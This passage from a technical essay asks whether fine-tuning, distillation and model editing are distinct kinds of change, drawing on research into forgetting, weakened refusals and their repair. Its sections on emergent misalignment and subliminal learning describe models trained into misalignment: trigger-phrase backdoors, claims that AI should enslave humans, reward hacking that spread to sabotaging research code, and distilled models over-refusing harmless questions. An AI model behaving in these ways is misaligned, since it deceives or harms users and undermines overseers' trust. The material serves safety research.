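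The experiments used LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned for code or mathematics, and RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text. In LLaMA2-7B, the ten strongest directions of each matrix included intruders at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, and neither did a LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048. But when the team held α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, even very high ranks produced intruders.

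The difference in shape had some relation to behaviour. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with LoRA usually forgot less of their original training than fully fine-tuned models, but at high learning rates they forgot more. The number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting in RoBERTa (0.97) and less strongly in LLaMA2-7B (0.59), but had no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix of one LLaMA model to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. Reducing an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting.

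That control is not quite an equal comparison, because shrinking an original direction damages the base model, whereas shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes interventions of equal size. It attributes intruders to the strength of the update and predicts how strong an update must be for one to appear in a given layer. Layers above their predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without reducing task performance. Counting intruders also seems too crude a measure, since *VeFA* (2025) reports layers where a moderate number of intruders contained a large share of the update. The strength of the change in each layer is therefore a better guide to forgetting than whether the method is called LoRA.

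LoRA's tendency to preserve old behaviour can also be a safety drawback for someone who inherits a compromised model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) concerns backdoors planted in a model before its current owner received it. Full fine-tuning on ordinary data tends to overwrite these backdoors, while LoRA often leaves them working. According to the paper's analysis, LoRA's low rank alone doesn't explain this difference well.

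More direct evidence on refusals comes from Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They started from models trained to refuse dangerous requests, fine-tuned them on harmless tasks, and measured how often an attack then got an answer that didn't open with a refusal phrase. The figures below are averages across direct requests and three methods of disguising them, and lower figures are safer.

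| Starting model | Training task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 20.8% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, other safety data | School mathematics | 19.2% | 13.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Medical questions | 7.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sorting news | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | School mathematics | 10.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, taught to refuse | School mathematics | 8.8% | 47.5% |
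| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harder mathematics | 9.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Harder mathematics | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | School mathematics | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | School mathematics | 5.4% | 12.9% |

LoRA was safer than full fine-tuning in five of these ten pairs and less safe in the other five. Kim and colleagues were testing a protection method, not comparing the two kinds of training, so the pairs are not well matched. Each result comes from a single run, the LoRA runs used a learning rate several times higher, and the two kinds of training did not always teach the task equally well. On the harder mathematics, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.3% after LoRA and 12.1% after full fine-tuning. Phrase matching is also an unreliable measure of harm. The largest gap in the table came mostly from one attack method, which succeeded 82% of the time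 after LoRA and 0.2% of the time after full fine-tuning. These results don't support a rule that either is safer, though they can't rule out a real difference under matched conditions.

### Examples or rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers, and training makes them more probable. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The answers may come from the model or from elsewhere.

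Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If a reward is given for any correct answer, the smallest change that reaches perfect accuracy keeps A and B in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. A supervised dataset in which every solution uses method B pulls the model towards using B every time. Both models would solve every problem, but the second has moved further from where it began. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

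$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here q is the old probability distribution and p is the new one. The distance is ln 2.5 (about 0.92) for the rewarded model and ln 10 (about 2.30) for the supervised one.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this explains a difference in forgetting. At equal performance on the new task, their models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than their supervised ones did. Under either kind of training, they could predict forgetting well from how far a model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. In a small test problem, they also worked out which set of correct answers required the least movement, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

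Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Retaining by Doing*, from experiments on Llama and Qwen models. They attributed the advantage mainly to the model learning from its own current output. On this account, "supervised" and "reinforcement" are proxies for how likely the model already was to write the text it trains on. That likelihood would then also matter within supervised training, for instance when the answers come from a teacher model.

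Reinforcement fine-tuning on harmless tasks may preserve refusal better than supervised fine-tuning does, since refusal is something the model learned earlier. Much of the work on weakened refusals can't test this, because it uses only supervised examples. Even if it is true, it applies only to behaviour a model already has. A reward can also teach new misbehaviour, and training that stays close to the model's own output offers no obvious protection against that.

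### Adapters kept separate and adapters merged

A merged adapter gives the same answers as a separate one, so merging can't change how often the model refuses. It only makes the adapter harder to remove, which can help when the adapter is meant to make the model safer. If the adapter is kept separate, anyone who has both the model and the adapter files can leave it out.

Merging matters more when a developer does it repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. After a single round of training, LoRA models had usually forgotten less than fully fine-tuned ones, but over the sequence they lost performance on earlier tasks faster, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. Each round had added its own intruders, and the team took this as a reason to keep adapters separate. *VeFA* likewise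 suggests that intruders may cause conflicts when people merge several adapters.

These experiments measured abilities but not refusals, so it is only a guess that safety training would wear away in the same way. They suggest that the number of merges in a model's history could be worth recording. A model card that describes the latest round as "LoRA fine-tuning" would be accurate but would omit five earlier rounds.

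### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instruction data without harmful examples, then had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to several hundred dangerous requests. The share of answers given the highest harmfulness grade rose from about 5% to about a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to between 16% and 19% for Llama.

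The effect persists in newer models, though its size varies widely. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) put four models with three to eight billion weights through one round of LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. They used the same recipe for up to five subjects per model, which gave 16 fine-tuned versions. Fifteen of the 16 had a lower average refusal rate across seven tests than the original model.

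Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered refusal rates only slightly, by between 0 and 5.6 percentage points. General instruction data lowered them by 26 to 44 points in every model. The effect of code depended almost entirely on the model. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell by 0.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 64.5, from 78.1% to 13.6%. All these changes have the same operation, training signal and purpose, so none of the divisions discussed so far separates them.

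The answer also depends on the choice of test. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on medical data, refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard set and 22.1% in another. Seth and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of publicly released models in which Khan and colleagues also found that results varied between benchmarks within a single model family.

General tests can miss the damage. In one of the case studies, a model that Seth and colleagues had fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions still refused 87.5% of generic harmful requests, down from 91.5% before fine-tuning. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already did poorly on this test, so fine-tuning worsened an existing fault.

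### Narrow data, broad effects

In those experiments, the models mostly lost caution that they had learned earlier. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some contained dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

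The study's controls are its most informative part for classifying changes. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same insecure code with user requests explaining that it was for a security class. Both controls used the same operation and training signal as the misaligned model, and almost the same amount of data, but the apparent intention behind the answers was different. Another model, trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the misalignment.

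The team also compared their model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The second model complied with dangerous requests far more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so a refusal test would have wrongly ranked it as the worse of the two for this problem.

The misbehaviour was "broad" in the sense that it spread to unrelated subjects, but most of the model's output remained normal. The model misbehaved in one in five answers to the chosen questions, and in about 6% of answers to a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect did not fade in stronger models, and the extended version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50%.

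Other researchers have since produced the effect with different training methods. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues did so with full fine-tuning and with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. They found the effect in three model families, including a model with only half a billion weights. The same year, a team at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could also cause it when incorrect answers were rewarded. Researchers at Anthropic then saw it arise from reward hacking, in which a model learns to pass its programming tests by cheating. Those models also misbehaved in other ways, including by trying to sabotage research code. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this spread to other misbehavior, which fits Betley's security-class control.

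This is evidence against the idea that a developer can tell from the training data how targeted a change will be. A dataset can cover a narrow subject even when the simplest way to fit it is a general change in the model's character. The OpenAI team found some support for this explanation in the model's activations, where a direction associated with toxic personas became more active after the training. They could increase or reduce the misalignment by changing the activations along that direction. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed it, so a very small amount of further training can make a model more or less misaligned.

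### Repairs and their limits

Kim and colleagues propose WSR-Tune, a method that protects refusals during fine-tuning. It rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates, fitted to the activations that occur when the model refuses dangerous requests, and freezes the most important tenth of the coordinates. It does this instead of freezing the individual weights that matter most for refusing because a behaviour can depend on a combination of weights, and if only some of them are frozen, changes to the others can still disrupt it.

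Suppose refusals depend on how the first output number responds to the input (1, 1). That response is the sum of the two weights in the top row of W. Freezing the new coordinate means requiring that

$$\Delta w_{11}+\Delta w_{12}=0$$

Training can still raise one weight if it lowers the other by the same amount. Such changes can help the model learn the new task, and they leave its response to (1, 1) unchanged.

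When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on mathematics, WSR-Tune reduced the average attack success rate from 20.8% to 6.9%, while accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. For the 13B version, the attack success rate fell from 10.0% to 1.4% and accuracy rose. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, safety improved by less than half a percentage point.

The new coordinates may contribute less than the paper's title implies. Freezing the most important weights in the ordinary coordinates already reduced attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 9.2%, with slightly better accuracy than WSR-Tune. The separation between safety and task was also only partial, since the frozen part accounted for 53% of the activation energy (the summed squares of the activations) on safety examples and 36% on mathematics examples. A version for LoRA reduced the worst result in the table above from 47.5% to 10.4%, but it was marginally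 worse than plain LoRA at sorting news. Developers have to apply the method before fine-tuning begins, so it can't help someone who downloads a model that has already lost its refusals.

Some repairs to a finished model take seconds. SafeTune, a library by Seth and colleagues, includes several that add back a weight difference obtained from safety training. It also supports retraining from the original model under a safety constraint, and unlearning harmful answers. On the version of Llama-3.2-3B most damaged by training on code, adding back the weight difference raised the refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%. Constrained retraining raised it to 89.0%, and unlearning to 99.1%.

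The last two figures exceed the original model's refusal rate of 78.1%. This may be an improvement, or the repaired models may now refuse too readily. The average covers only requests that a model should refuse. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher average as proof of safety, so they measure needless refusals separately.

It is hard to judge in advance how strongly to apply a repair, and an untested repair can make the model worse. In a medical case study, fine-tuning had reduced the refusal rate on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. A calibrated repair raised it to 72.0% in about four seconds, with no loss on medical questions. A different repair, applied at full strength, lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and left the model scoring 20.7% on the medical questions, compared with 52.5% for the original.

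The comparisons also use one training recipe and single runs. Seth and colleagues leave open whether a repair survives another round of fine-tuning. This gap is serious because an organisation that customises a model once will often do so again when its data changes.

### Which division predicts safety best?

None of the three distinctions divides fine-tuning into classes well, but the training signal comes closest. It gives some indication of how far a model's outputs will move from the original's, and that distance predicts the loss of earlier abilities. That the distance also predicts the loss of refusals is still mostly an inference. Full and low-rank training change the weights in visibly different ways, but the evidence on whether they affect refusals differently is mixed, and emergent misalignment occurs with both. Keeping an adapter separate affects how the model can be handled later,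 but not its answers.

The content of the training and the choice of starting model seem to matter more than the type of operation. In Betley's experiment, changing the explanation in the user's request was enough to determine whether the trained model became misaligned. In the tests by Seth and colleagues, training on code with the same recipe left one model almost unharmed but removed most of another's refusals. A classification based on operations can't capture either of these differences, however finely it divides fine-tuning.

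It therefore makes sense to keep fine-tuning as one class and record the other differences as attributes of each change: the starting model, what the training rewarded, the strength of the update and the number of earlier rounds. The hospital in the earlier example could correctly enter "LoRA, rank eight, medical data" in its change log, but it would have to test the model to find out whether it still refuses dangerous requests, preferably with more than one set of prompts, including some from its own field.

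## Does distillation modify a model or make a new one?

Fine-tuning involves one model, while distillation involves two, a teacher and a student. Developers usually distill a model because it is too large to run cheaply. Training changes only the student's weights. The finished student could be called an altered version of the model it started as, a derivative of the teacher, or a new model. The best description depends mainly on the student's starting weights.

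### The distillation objective

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the teacher gives them p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the student gives them q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that tracks how far fine-tuning moves a model's outputs:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.2355-0.0811-0.0693\approx 0.085$$

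The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. The divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical.

A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the divergence with respect to those scores is q − p, here (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so a training step raises the first token's score and lowers the other two. Moving the scores by one full gradient step changes the student's probabilities to about (0.57, 0.26, 0.17) and reduces the divergence to 0.036. In a real model, the step changes the weights that produce the scores, and the loss is an average over many positions in many texts.

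Some developers reverse the roles of p and q, which gives 0.092 for the same numbers. The reversed version mainly penalises a student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

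Developers can often see only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so they collect its answers and fine-tune the student on them. When the teacher writes the first of the three tokens, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which overshoots. The average gradient over the teacher's choices, which occur in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is again (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Training on sampled text therefore has the same target, but each example carries less information. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, the target changes, and the student drifts towards giving that token a probability of 1. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six students of its reasoning model R1, built by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

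### Three descriptions of the result

Afdideh and colleagues classify distillation as cross-model transfer and count the student as a new model, which makes sense if the student and teacher have different shapes. They also say someone should audit the teacher's origin and biases.

On a second view, distillation is fine-tuning with unusual data. If the R1 students had learned from human-written answers, people would call them fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and the weight difference would have the same form. This view fits students that were already trained models well, but it omits the teacher's role.

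The third view, which some licences take, is that a student is a derivative of its teacher. But if any training on a model's output creates a derivative, the class of derivatives becomes very large, because a lot of text on the web now comes from language models.

| Student's starting weights | New model? | Fine-tuned student? | Derivative of the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | No, there was no trained model to change | In behaviour, but not in weights |
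| The teacher's own base model | Only in the sense of a new file | Yes | Yes, and the two also share a parent |
| A copy of the teacher | No | Yes, if anything changes | Yes, but trivially |

No column fits all three students, so the word "distillation" alone can't settle whether a model is new.

### Starting from random weights

The starting weights also affect what the student can later do, even when they have no visible effect on its answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using small models trained for the purpose. They aimed to remove Korean from a model that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from another that had learned all four arithmetic operations. For each model, they also trained an ideal teacher that had never seen the unwanted material.

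They then distilled each ideal teacher into two students, one that started with random weights and one that started as the original model, which still had the unwanted ability. Both students' divergence from the teacher fell to nearly zero. But when the team trained them on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps, the student that started as the original model regained the ability quickly, while the one that started with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the ideal teacher.

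Both students were trained with the same teacher, texts and loss, and they produced nearly identical outputs. Recording each one only as "distilled from the ideal teacher" would have omitted the one difference that mattered.

In practice nobody has an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues instead used models in which three existing unlearning methods had suppressed the ability. Students with random weights again relearned it more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. Results depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the weakest results came from a method that had reduced the teacher's accuracy to 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method.

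This protection is expensive, because the students trained for as many steps as the original models had. The team's cheaper version, UNDO, keeps part of the suppressed model and replaces the rest with noise before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is all the weights, N is random noise, α is the share of the old weights lost, and β is the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60–80% of the compute that retraining did. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

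The results on a real model are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average, and some other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. The team could not add much more noise because the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25 and to 25% at α = 0.6, which is what guessing would give. They attribute the drop to too little repair, since their budget limited them to distilling on 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger budget.

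UNDO can also fall between modifying a model and making a new one. The student starts from the suppressed model's weights when α is 0 and from random weights when α and β are both 1. Settings in between produce partly new students. Resistance to relearning generally rose with α, but *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that distance from the original weights predicts resistance less reliably than a measure of whether the change fell on the weights that the unwanted knowledge depends on.

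### Distilling a model into itself

If teacher and student are identical, their output probabilities are equal (p = q), so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. Self-distillation therefore needs a difference between the two copies. UNDO creates one by damaging the student, while other methods alter the teacher. For example, *SHRED* (2026), an unlearning method, trains a model to match its own output with the scores of selected tokens lowered.

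*DUET* (2026) gives the teacher copy a prompt that makes it withhold a subject, and trains the student copy to answer in the same way without the prompt. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the original model scored 39.99 on a measure of how much it revealed. The prompt alone reduced this to 4.52, but a second prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions brought it back to 37.62. The distilled model scored 5.98, and only 7.27 after the same countermeasure. Distillation had turned a temporary change to the input into a lasting change to the weights. (The countermeasure was only a prompt, so it remains open how well the result would hold up against further training.)

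Calling DUET's student a new model would be odd, because it has one parent, the same shape as that parent and a well-defined ΔW. But the definition of cross-model transfer would still cover it if taken literally, even though only one model was involved.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student that starts from the teacher's base model can pick up traits that its training data never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

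1. The researchers give a teacher a standing instruction, for instance that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, 10,000 of them in this study, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal far more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that using computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers also worked. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which abilities and backdoors, not only preferences, passed to the student. The student may also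 end up with a trait related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the exact trait can miss part of the effect.

The small matrix W from the earlier sections shows how this could happen. Let the student be W, and let the teacher be W plus the rank-one change ΔW₁, which stands for the trait. The training data contain only the input (1, 0), for which the teacher gives (3, 3) and the student (2, 1). One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the student to

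$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Training also changes the student's output for the input (1, 1), which was not in the training data. The output moves from (2, 4) to (2.5, 5), a quarter of the way to the teacher's (4, 8). This happens because the trait is the only difference between the two models, so any correction towards the teacher is a correction towards the trait. If the student has a different base, training also corrects for every other difference. For example, if its output for (1, 0) were (5, 4), the same training would lower both numbers, although the trait raises them.

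Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for models that start from the same weights, under certain conditions. They failed to get transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the same starting weights.

It is not strictly required, at least in small models. Tang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of research models whose starting weights and order of training data can be varied separately. They trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured a particular animal, then counted how often a student came to favour that animal more than every control student did.

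| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is above chance in every row, but it is much stronger between same-model pairs. Most of these models have only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

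Sharing a base model did not consistently help when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. One reason may be that the probabilities carry information about animals that the texts leave out. The texts never mentioned bears, but the teacher still assigned a probability to "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 spellings of animal names from the loss, in a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer dropped sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained from one Pythia model to a larger one.

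Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found transfer even with full fine-tuning, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA seems too strong, but it is fragile. One Qwen student in Nief's study, trained and tested with Qwen's default instruction, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without that instruction the figure was 12.9%, not much above the original model's 8.9%, so a tester who left it out would have found almost no effect.

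*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation for both the fragility and the role of the base model. On this account, the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector through its weights. Such a vector would mean little in a model whose activations are arranged differently.

### Why ancestry belongs in the record

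Suppose two hospitals fine-tune their models on the same file of numbers, which a teacher model generated. Only the first hospital's model shares a base with the teacher. Evidence so far suggests that this model is much more likely to pick up the teacher's trait, and nobody could tell this from reading the file. Ancestry therefore predicts something that the operation, the purpose and the visible data do not, so it meets the earlier condition for counting as a separate property.

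The relevant fact is how two family trees relate, one tracing the models a student's weights came from and the other tracing its teachers. Current records tend to hold only the first. Hugging Face's labels can name the model a student started from, but they have no category for its teacher, so a student of R1 built on Qwen would appear as a fine-tune of Qwen. More distant ancestors may matter as well. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes chains in which each student becomes the next teacher. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later students.

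For a student that began as a trained model, "fine-tuned on the outputs of X" is probably a better change log entry than "distilled" because it names the base, the operation and the teacher. The term "new model" is best kept for students that started from random or nearly random weights.

### How much refusal survives

A distilled student can lose refusals because training weakens the ones it already had, as in ordinary fine-tuning, or because it learns to imitate a teacher that no longer refuses.

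Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the first kind of loss in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled larger models into three small models from the same families, using harmless instructions. The small models already refused dangerous requests. Half of the training loss was based on the teacher's probabilities and half on the dataset's answers. They also fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher. The figures are the percentage of dangerous requests that succeeded, so lower is safer.

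| Student | Test set | Before | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

In four of the six rows, distillation and fine-tuning did about the same damage, which supports the view that distillation is mostly fine-tuning. On HarmBench, the Llama and Gemma students did worse after distillation. The teachers' own safety training did not protect the students.

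All these runs used chat format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. Without the markers, the damage was usually smaller, and Gemma's figure fell from 51.4% to 19.2%. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their figures fit that conclusion only loosely. The Llama student's HarmBench figure was 13.4% when only the student used chat format, 11.4% when only the teacher did, and 39.8% when both did, so the match between the two formats may matter more than either one.

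For inherited faults, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened refusal in two teachers to varying degrees and trained students from the same model families on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. They then calculated what share of the teacher's decline had passed to the student:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{rise in the student's harmful answers}}{\text{rise in the teacher's harmful answers}}$$

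The most weakened Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave harmful answers 92% of the time, up from 4%. Its student gave them 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a student of the intact teacher. The student's increase was therefore 54/88 of the teacher's, or τ = 0.61. For Llama-2-7B, the highest τ was 0.32, and students gave harmful answers less than about 5% of the time until the teacher was badly compromised. Each figure is based on 100 requests and a single judge model. The study didn't include students from a different model family than their teacher, so it can't show whether shared ancestry was necessary.

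Results for reasoning models are less uniform. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones and found the distilled models much too cautious about harmless moral questions, refusing 32.00% of them against 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models. They were not cautious enough about events after their training data ended, declining only 8.15% of those questions. They also leaked private information less often than the instruction-tuned models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the six R1 students in Chinese and found them 2.17% less accurate than their base models at recognising risky content, but somewhat less likely to give harmful answers.

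Choosing safe examples doesn't guarantee a safe student either. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), students trained only on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. The researchers traced this to risky habits in the reasoning that preceded the safe answers. Removing every example with such a habit would have left 6.6% of the data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the gap in safety between teacher and student did not vary with the teacher's size or capability, so using a bigger or more capable teacher would not reliably narrow it.

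Incomplete inheritance can also be useful. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher model so strongly towards refusal that the model refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The teacher's students became safer without inheriting this over-refusal, so a teacher can be useful for safety training even if it refuses too often to be a usable product.

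## Does aiming at a single fact make model editing a separate class?

Model editing aims to change one fact a model has learned, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and leave everything else alone, whereas distillation can change almost everything a student model does. Model editing should be a separate class only if its formulas change the target fact more precisely than ordinary fine-tuning would.

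### A layer as a store of facts

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, made of two weight matrices with a non-linear step between them. Most editing methods treat the second matrix, W, as a key-value store. When the model reads "the Space Needle", the first matrix and the non-linear step produce a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. Multiplying the key by W gives the value, v = Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. Later layers use the value to produce "Seattle". The same matrix handles every key, so changing the value for one key can disturb the values for similar keys.

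In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) supported this account with a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual prompt and saved its activations. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model's answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved activation each time, to see which ones brought back the right answer.

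The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, recovered only 1.6 points there. The team concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject.

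### The rank-one edit

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), alters one of these matrices so that a chosen key k returns a new value v*. To find k, it averages the keys that the subject's name produces after about 50 short random texts. To find v*, it uses gradient descent to search for a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. This search alters no weights. The weights change only in the last step, which is a formula:

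$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the current one. C is the covariance matrix of the keys, which measures how often ordinary text produces keys in each direction. Like a single training step, the change has rank one.

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). If C is also the identity, the gap is (−1, 1) and the edit gives

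$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The input (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the key, still returns (0, 1). But the input (1, 1), which overlaps the key, now returns (0, 2) instead of (1, 1), so the edit has unintentionally changed any fact stored under that input.

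The matrix C can move this side effect somewhere else. Suppose ordinary text produces the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. Then, up to a scale factor that cancels out,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This edit also sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. It instead changes the output for (0, 1), a key that the sampled text never produced. So the precision of an edit depends partly on a guess about which inputs the model will receive later.

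### Many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. They put the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K, put the corresponding gaps in a matrix R, and solve for a single update:

$$\Delta W=RK^{\top}(C_0+KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

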